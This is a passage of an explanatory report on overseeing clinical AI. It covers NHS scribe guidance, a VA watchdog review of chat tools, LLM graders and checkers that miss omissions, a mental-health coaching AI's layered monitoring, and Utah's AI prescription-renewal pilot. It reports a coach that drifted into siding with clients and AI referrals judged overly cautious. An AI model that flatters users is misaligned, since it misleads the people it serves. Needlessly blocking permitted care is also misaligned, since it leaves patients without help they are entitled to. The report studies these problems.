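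NHS England has since revised and extended its advice. The second version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, is for the chief information officers who lead adoption. In it, NHS England promised templates for hazard logs and safety cases. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lists further documents planned through 2026 and 2027. The guidance NHS England published on April 2, 2026 is mainly about data protection. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), clinicians don't need patients' explicit consent to use a scribe in their care, but they do have to be open about using it.

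The hospital also has to check whether its scribe is a medical device. In 2025, NHS England held that any product that summarizes consultations needs at least the lowest class of device registration. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* describes newer guidance in which the device regulator confirms that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are devices. A scribe that gains a feature for suggesting treatment could therefore need a different certification from the one the hospital checked at purchase.

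Clinicians remain responsible for their use of AI even when the hospital controls it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to use only products their organization has approved, and reminds them that they are professionally responsible for what a scribe records on their behalf. The English system also requires a named safety officer to assess the risks of the tool as a whole before it is used with patients. Assessing risk is a different job from stopping a live system, so a hospital should still record whether its safety officer can order a suspension and who can do so when the officer is away.

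### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for military veterans. In October 2025 its inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, began examining how VA clinicians used generative AI.

VA allowed staff to use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information, writes a prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record. Neither tool could search the web at the time, so their information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

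The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a warning about generative AI before finishing the review. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated January 15, found that VA's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the technology's risks. The department's chief AI officer and the acting director of a three-person AI institute were leading the work through an informal collaboration, and they had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the chat tools.

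The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. VA couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, but an app for sharing prompts gave some indication. Of the 135 prompts staff had uploaded, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing care. The app was on an internal site with 10,997 active users over 90 days. VA offered tips on writing prompts but didn't vet the ones that staff shared.

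Shared prompts can spread an error without any individual reviewer seeing how far it has spread. If a popular prompt asks for the patient's medications but doesn't tell the model to prefer the latest note, every clinician who copies it could get outdated doses, and each would see only their own patients' drafts. The inspector general cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation by Asgari and colleagues, who found a 1.5% rate of invented content and a 3.5% rate of omissions. They judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major.

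VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized each user's responsibility. One told the inspectors that federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." This reading had a basis, since the White House budget office had told agencies in an April 2025 memo to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation. But the same memo requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety.

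VA had not classed either chat tool as high-impact, although 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory had that status, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. One of the 215 was the ambient scribe that VA was piloting. VA tested the scribe before deployment, assessed its impact, monitored its performance, trained users, collected their feedback and provided additional human oversight.

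The best defense of VA's decision is that a chat tool isn't the principal basis for anything, because a clinician decides what to do with the text. Responding to the January memo, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. But clinicians also review what the scribe writes, and VA still considered the scribe high-impact. Most of the clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe. The inspector general also rejected the comparison with search engines, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes something new, such as a visit note.

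VA would also have struggled to learn from any mistakes. Its staff submit about 180,000 patient safety reports a year, and the inspectors found no mentions of AI when they searched them. That is very weak evidence that the tools were harmless, because the reporting form had no category for AI. The patient safety center's AI lead said a manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without identifying AI's role. The center had asked in 2025 for an AI option on the form, which VA shares with the Defense Department, but nobody had made a formal decision.

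VA also didn't label AI-written text in the medical record. If it had discovered that a popular prompt left out allergies, it couldn't have found the affected notes to correct them. A doctor can report an error, but only the organization can add a category to the incident form or a label to every note.

The inspector general made three recommendations to the head of VA's health system:

1. Define which clinical uses of general-purpose chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
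2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chat tools.
3. Build AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

VA agreed with the second and third and agreed "in principle" with the first, and it set April 2027 as the target for all three. It promised guidance that would require testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, and training for specific uses, with penalties for staff who misuse the tools. It had already given the patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee after the January memo. The center planned to add an AI category to the incident form and to look for AI's role when it investigates the causes of serious events.

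The VA case supports part of the argument for hospital control. Telling each user to be careful left nobody able to see a pattern, and the remedies all had to come from the organization. But VA left the work to users even though it already had an AI office, a patient safety center and experience of overseeing the scribe properly, which shows that an organization can have the powers it needs and not use them.

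### Oversight after launch

Other evidence suggests that VA isn't unusual. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use.

Yesil, a physician, concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which is a stronger claim than the finding supports. Researchers often write up a project around the time of its launch, so some of these hospitals may have had monitoring that the published studies left out. The sample of twelve is also small, and Yesil doesn't name the review or say how many of its deployments, if any, involved generative AI. The result is consistent with a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy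 (2026), which discusses gaps in how organizations track and monitor clinical AI tools, but doesn't show how often hospitals fail to monitor their AI scribes.

A hospital can answer this criticism with fairly ordinary evidence: an up-to-date inventory of its AI tools, the name of the person who can suspend each one, its latest local test results, and a list of the reports it received and what it did about them. Dates of past suspensions would be especially useful, because a hospital that has used dozens of AI tools for several years without pausing any has either been lucky or not monitored them closely.

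### Cost, size and self-interest

Good oversight is expensive. ONC's committee would include clinicians, data scientists, people who run machine-learning systems and specialists in how humans use technology. A large academic hospital may already employ all of these people, but a 25-bed rural hospital almost certainly doesn't. CHAI's slides list the limits that community health centers face, including weak IT, small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little bargaining power with vendors.

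ONC advises small organizations to "wait for better evidence" on the AI practice. That was prudent, but it is hard to follow when AI comes as a feature of software the clinic already has, or when a doctor opens a chat tool on her own phone. A clinic that is officially waiting may have staff who use AI without its knowledge.

CHAI suggests that small organizations share services with their peers and use its free templates. Joint testing is promising because clinics that use the same scribe don't each need to evaluate the model. Each clinic still needs to check that the tool works with its own records, but that is a smaller job. In England, SSLMCs advises that a clinical safety officer should oversee every scribe deployment, but few family practices could employ their own. Even with shared services, the smaller the organization, the more its patients depend on the manufacturer having tested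 the product properly.

Self-interest is a harder problem because more money doesn't solve it. A hospital buys AI to save staff time or see more patients. The executive who chose the tool may also be the person who hears complaints about it, and suspending the tool means admitting a mistake and losing the savings. Hospital managers also control the reviewers' workload, so they can weaken review without changing any policy.

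Outside standards help, but the organizations that write them have interests too. CHAI's more than 3,000 members include both start-ups and established companies, and the Joint Commission's customers are the hospitals it certifies. Including industry makes the guidance more likely to be practical, but it may also partly explain why the clearest instruction to let staff turn AI off came from a federal office.

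An inspector general pressed VA to change. That inspector general didn't buy the tools, could read internal documents and interview the leaders responsible, and published the results. VA began to involve its patient safety center after the inspector general's first memo. Most private hospitals have no equivalent of an inspector general, so the managers who bought a tool may be the only people who can discover that they should suspend it.

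## The case for automated checks and human review of samples

If 5% of drafts contain an error, a clinician who reads them all to find recurring errors spends most of her time on drafts that have none. Some researchers think this wastes scarce attention. They would have software screen every output, while clinicians read the ones it flags and a sample of the rest.

*Artificial Authority*, a January 2026 review, describes a study in which a language model scored a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

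Having people read every output may be less safe than combining automated checks with human review of samples. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This fits AHRQ's warning about complacency when a system is usually right.

Whether screening is safer depends on how many errors the software flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, reviewers who read everything caught 30. Suppose that reviewers who read only flagged drafts have more time for each and catch 90% of the errors in them. The software would then have to flag two-thirds of all errors for reviewers to catch the same 30. If it flags fewer, the hospital saves time but releases more errors.

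### A coaching tool with three layers of checks

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, runs an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. No clinician reads the coach's replies before the client does. Scult and colleagues describe how the company oversaw 352,649 of the coach's conversations over ten months.

The first layer is design and testing. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which allow it to help clients reflect and practice skills but not to diagnose, recommend drugs, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. The company tests each new version in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of his medication. A language model grades the coach, and staff compare a sample of the model's grades with human ratings.

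The second layer works during the conversation, where one model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency while another writes a reply. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or all of them.

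In the third layer, another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Licensed psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They prioritize safety events, sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and read a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison.

The second layer checks the client's messages for danger but doesn't check the coach's replies for mistakes. A bad reply to an ordinary message can therefore reach the client, and staff can only find it afterwards. For example, reviewers noticed that the coach kept siding with clients in their conflicts with other people. It carried so much of the earlier conversation forward that its replies had come to reflect the client's point of view. The company shortened the coach's memory, and the coach's scores for this problem improved. Reviewers also found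 that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the model's threshold.

These examples show that sampling can expose a pattern, but the main numerical result is less informative. Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, but Scult and colleagues don't give the two rates. Suppose the software flags 10% of conversations, and reviewers find that 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, the software would flag 20 poor ones and miss 45. A fourfold difference is a good reason to read flagged conversations first, but the software could still miss most of the poor ones.

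All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy. Three work there, one advises the company and one is collaborating with it on research. Their account may still be accurate, and they disclose some of the tool's failures, but nobody independent has checked how many failures the process missed.

### Checking draft messages against past replies

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested software that checks the AI's draft. They built it at Stanford from three months of messages between patients and clinicians.

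They first needed a list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers drafted one, and a language model applied it to 1,000 messages and proposed new categories when none fitted. A physician then reorganized the result into 59 types of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, privacy, accessibility and bias. The checker uses the list as follows:

1. It takes the patient's message, the AI's draft reply and information from the record, such as the last clinical note.
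2. It searches an archive of past messages from the same physician, department and specialty. A separate program turns each message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages about similar things have similar numbers.
3. It retrieves up to five of the most similar messages, along with the replies that clinicians actually sent.
4. A language model reads all of this and decides whether the draft contains any error, with an explanation.
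5. If it finds an error, the model picks the matching types from the list and gives a confidence score for each.

The past replies are meant to show the checker how local clinicians handle similar questions. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts without using the checker's answers, and Chen and colleagues compared the results with and without step 3.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
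|---|---|---|
| Drafts on which the checker and physician listed exactly the same errors | 33 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Physician's errors that the checker found | 30 of 102 (29%) | 59 of 102 (58%) |
| Checker's errors that the physician didn't list | 102 of 132 (77%) | 75 of 134 (56%) |

Past replies help, since the checker found twice as many errors with them and a smaller share of its flags were false. But its 50% agreement with the physician is only slightly better than that of a checker that never flagged anything, which would have agreed with her on 43 of the 100 drafts. The better version flagged 36 drafts and the physician 57, so it must have passed at least 21 drafts that she thought contained an error.

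The checker was particularly poor at detecting when a draft broke a clinic's own procedures, which often aren't written down. It also flagged many clear instructions as ambiguous. Retrieval may also be weak where a clinic's doctors routinely leave out a warning, because their past replies will make the omission look normal.

Chen and colleagues also ran the checker on 1,570 drafts to compare those clinicians used with those they discarded. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians were apparently avoiding the worst drafts. The errors in the used drafts were more often subtle, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care. This pattern is based on only 36 errors in the used drafts, but a busy clinician would most want a second check for subtle errors like these.

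### Language models as graders of clinical text

The best evidence for automated checks comes from studies that give the software a narrow question. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), physicians chose three facts that each patient's discharge summary had to include. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI-written summary included each fact. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' vote scored 0.81 against the majority of a seven-physician panel, while individual physicians averaged 0.67 against their colleagues. The models did at least as well as a single physician on this task, though the study covered only 30 patients.

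However, the models can't detect that a fact is missing from a summary unless someone has put it on the list. In the furosemide case, they would probably have detected the error if a doctor had listed "dose returned to 40 mg", but a doctor who thought to list that might well have checked the dose herself.

Broader grading has gone less well. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with expert panels on German clinical documents. The most sensitive model missed 10% of the major and critical errors in letters to cancer patients (margin of error from 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. The least sensitive missed 87%. A model rating summaries for qualities such as accuracy and brevity gave a different score from the experts 57% of the time.

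All six models were also biased toward model-written text. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 85% of comparisons, but the model that agreed with them most closely chose it in only 66%. Pakull and colleagues tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so the leading commercial models may do better. They conclude that these graders can help decide what clinicians read first but shouldn't be the only check.

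### Shared blind spots

A check is most useful when it doesn't share the generator's weaknesses. If a generator gets 5% of drafts wrong and a checker misses 10% of those errors at random, only 0.5% of drafts go out wrong. But if the checker is also a language model and misses the kinds of errors that language models make, the figure could be close to 5%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set, when two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies. A hospital that buys its checker from a different vendor therefore gets less independence than it might expect, and better models may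 not solve the problem.

The most important errors that automated checks miss in clinical notes are probably omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Fox works at Composo, which included its own automated grader in the tests. The team made 500 flawed notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and asked models to score each flawed note and its correct version. Eight versions of the grader scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

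Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an invented symptom gives the model text to compare with the transcript, while an omission does not. The graders improved when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They still missed most omissions, and caught almost none when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

A checker that tests only whether each statement has a source would pass the outdated furosemide dose, and a reviewer who clicks the source link might too.

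Supporters can reply that the checker doesn't have to be a language model. The simple dose check, for example, has different weaknesses from the model that wrote the draft. That's a good answer for doses, allergies and patients' names, which hospitals store as structured data, but it doesn't help with a symptom that the patient mentioned once and the scribe left out.

Another reply is to measure how often the errors overlap. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that before deploying a model, hospitals have a clinician and the model diagnose the same cases separately, then count how often both are wrong. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but the audit finds 1.5%, so the hospital can't treat the errors as independent. A hospital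 could test a generator and its checker in the same way.

Keeping the two judgments separate is harder in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A checker has to read the draft before judging it, so it always answers second.

### Where to set the alarm

Any checker can catch more errors by flagging more outputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes leave out something important. At the rates Fox and colleagues measured, three ways of checking would produce these results:

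| Method | Omissions flagged | Omissions missed | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each fact, flag only missing critical facts | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Use one longer prompt that lists and checks the facts | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Check each fact, also flag less important ones | 59 | 41 | 321 |

With the third method, clinicians would read 380 notes to find 59 omissions and would miss another 41. In the earlier example, screening had to flag two-thirds of errors to match full review, and none of the three methods flags that many. When Fox and colleagues ran the first two methods on real notes from commercial scribes, the methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that an earlier check had cleared, although some of those notes may have had omissions.

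*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could screen chatbots' answers to medical questions. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the screening would have saved almost no work.

Flagging only the outputs a model is unsure about would also miss dangerous errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 34 models gave the same answer to a radiology question when asked repeatedly. Average consistency was 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could have seriously harmed a patient. A flagging threshold set between those averages would let many dangerous answers through.

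### When the checker and the clinician disagree

Grow Therapy's safety model can stop a conversation without human approval, but only the therapist can restart it. This seems sensible when a missed crisis could be fatal. However, a false alarm cuts off someone who may be distressed, as happened to the clients with panic symptoms.

For draft messages, Chen and colleagues expect clinicians to follow up the checker's flags. This would in effect give the clinician the final say, but if more than half the flags are false, she may start dismissing them carelessly. Amoei and colleagues would instead send disagreements to a second clinician who hasn't seen the case. They argue that always deferring to either the clinician or the model would destroy the independence that makes two opinions useful. In their example, the two would disagree in at least 140 of 1,000 cases. A hospital might pay for that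 many second opinions on chemotherapy doses, but not on routine messages.

The opposite disagreement, in which the checker passes an output that a clinician would consider wrong, is harder to deal with because she usually won't have seen the output. She can reject only the outputs that the software flags or the sample includes. No person has agreed to the rest, so there is no attestation for them. In California, a practice that sent unflagged messages this way would also have to tell patients that AI wrote them, since no licensed provider would have read them.

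Supporters fairly reply that a clinician who signs a note without reading it hasn't agreed to it in any useful sense either. They would make somebody responsible for the system instead. Amoei and colleagues want named people who can pause the tool and must order a new audit after any major update. Those people could answer for the threshold and the error rate, but they couldn't tell a particular patient why her summary was wrong.

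Scult and colleagues also point out that a coach would be much less useful between sessions if a person had to approve every reply. This argument is persuasive for a service that couldn't otherwise exist, but much weaker for discharge summaries, which a doctor has to sign anyway. The hospital can add an automatic check to those summaries and keep the doctor's review.

A hospital that still wants to stop reviewing every output could begin with full review and reduce it in stages, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals. Before each reduction, clinicians would have to read a random sample of about 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no dangerous errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained one. They would have to repeat this check whenever the vendor made a major change to the model.

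## The case for letting AI act without prior review

Some people argue that for certain narrow tasks, nobody needs to check an output before it takes effect. Suppose software is as good as a physician at deciding whether to renew a blood pressure drug, and passes the difficult cases to a physician. If a physician also has to approve the easy ones, she will nearly always agree. Her review costs money and makes the patient wait, and a patient whose renewal she wrongly holds up may run out of tablets. Her review is worth having only if the bad renewals she stops outweigh the good ones she delays.

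Renewals suit this argument because failing to renew a drug can also hurt people. A May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cited an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Only some of those patients lacked a renewal. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, and he counts being unable to afford the drug as friction.

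The Utah office also points out that ordinary renewals often get little review. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent blood tests. Most states, including Utah, let a pharmacist give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full medical record for every AI renewal would therefore hold the software to a higher standard than some existing services meet. But the office concedes the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Changes over time, such as declining kidney function, also matter most with long-term drugs.

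### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic offers a free AI health assistant and paid video visits with doctors. It signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026. The state published the terms as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although all the parties had signed it. A renewal works like this:

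1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests.
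4. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point.
5. The renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

The original list had 192 drugs. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in a headache remedy. The AI can't renew controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics, and it can't start a drug or change a dose.

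In its memo, the office also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems to conflict with the list, which includes furosemide and several other drugs that affect the kidneys or the body's salts. In the same memo, the office proposes requiring a blood test for patients on one of them, chlorthalidone.

The 74-year-old woman with heart failure could therefore use this service. Suppose a month after she leaves hospital, her family doctor tells her to stop furosemide because her kidneys are getting worse. Her bottle would still look valid, and so might the Surescripts record, since the office acknowledges that it can still list a stopped prescription as active. The AI would ask about recent changes, and she might well mention this one, but a doctor with her notes open wouldn't have to rely on her memory.

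### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after release |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

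Accounts also differ on whether the first 250 are patients or prescriptions. Under the signed agreement, they are patients, whatever drug they take. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), by the law firm Hooper Lundy, instead reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since changed the contract to something close to the law firm's version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

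The original list has nine classes of drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced. Pavelle says many users come straight back to renew a second or third drug, so these prescriptions could come from far fewer people.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases with identifying details removed. The company must also report any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

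From phase two onward, the pharmacist may be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient gets the drug. She can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the company has to track how often pharmacists do so. But the agreement doesn't provide for her to see the AI's interview with the patient, so she is better placed to notice an interaction with another drug than a symptom the AI misunderstood.

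Every renewal also carries a physician's name, which the office presents as a safeguard because it puts "an accountable practitioner" behind each order. But from phase two, a prescription can go out before that physician has read it. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division won't enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role was to be the named prescriber relying on the AI. An injured patient can still sue.

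### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest.

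Some accounts give the agreement rate as 97%, which measures something else. As Fierce Healthcare explains, a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
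| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reviewed the 655 approved renewals again. Another physician would probably have questioned some of them, so the 91% is the better measure of how often the AI agrees with a physician.

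People who want to drop prior review can find support in this table. The first physicians held up 65 renewals, and a second physician thought 43 of them could have gone ahead. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The disagreements also seem to have been mild. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

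But the sample was small, and the agreement rates depend on the judgment of Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review but has not yet reported its findings.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman with heart failure didn't tell the AI that her doctor had stopped her furosemide, the reviewer might not have known, and the AI and the reviewer would have agreed on a bad renewal. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews had the same problem. A better test would give the reviewer the patient's full medical record and measure how often the answer changed.

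The results also can't show what happens when the AI acts alone. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and a physician approved every renewal. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office says it must decide on any continuation, but it isn't clear whether it has approved one.

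### What a run of clean cases can rule out

If phase one ends without a serious error, the rule of three used for premarket tests applies here too. After *n* independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible rate |
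|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,250 (both phases) | 0.24% |

If phase one found no serious errors, that would be fairly good evidence that the AI makes them in fewer than 1 of every 20 renewals. It would be very weak evidence about a rare, grave error, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has started to bleed internally. If that happened once in 2,000 renewals, or about 50 times in 100,000, phase one would have an 88% chance of missing it, and even the two phases together would be slightly more likely than not to miss it.

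Phase three would probably expose the problem eventually. A 10% sample of those 100,000 renewals would include about five of the 50 errors, but the patients would already have the drug.

Counting each medication group separately helps because a problem with blood thinners is easy to miss among hundreds of safe allergy-tablet renewals. But even 250 blood-thinner cases with no serious errors would be consistent with a serious error rate of 1.2%, which is far too high for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

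These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that reviewers recognize every serious error and that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That could help patients, but the earlier clean cases would then have come from a different version. The office seems aware of this danger, since in its data sheet it welcomed the system's caution and said it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it.

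Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has shown that doctors' own renewals meet these standards. If a hurried physician makes a grave error once in 500 renewals, an AI that makes one in 2,000 would be an improvement. Utah could test this by having the same independent reviewers check a random set of ordinary renewals and a set of AI renewals without knowing which were which. This comparison would be much more informative than another few hundred AI renewals with no problems found.

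### The medical board and doctors' groups

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep getting refills without a reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

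The state refused to suspend the pilot the day after the board raised its concerns. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that the state's AI policy office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board only advises the department and could not order a suspension.

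The state's reply is reasonable for phase one but less reassuring for the later phases, when no physician reassesses the patient before the renewal goes out. The board's objection applies mainly to those phases. Officials pointed to physician review soon after release in phase two, random sampling in phase three, and regular physician visits throughout. But between visits, a bad renewal would be stopped before it reached the pharmacy only if the AI or the patient detected that something had changed.

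Officials have since set up a working group with the board. The May memo also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners and related drugs would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. The office decided against requiring access to patients' records because that would exclude too many people. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline for a reason.

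The national federation's 2024 guidance for medical boards makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that acts alone. In its proposal, Doctronic nevertheless cited the federation's call for boards and innovators to work together, and argued that routine refills are low-risk and deserve lighter scrutiny.

Doctors' groups mostly side with the Utah board. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the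 AI misses clinically important problems.

The evidence before launch was thin. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials considered a company analysis of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time. The AI's top diagnosis matched the physicians' in only 81% of those cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the analysis was weak evidence about whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

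Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes a critique in JAMA Health Forum, raises the separate concern that even a perfectly accurate renewal could lead a patient to miss a doctor's visit. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may find other problems when they come. The agreement limits how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician, which should reduce this risk, though a video visit about one drug may not replace a full checkup.

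The critique, by Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, also noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The Utah office later found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, but Mello points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet settled who is liable for the AI's errors. She considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use quickly leads to much broader ones. Utah has since listed Mello among its advisers.

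### From renewals to first prescriptions

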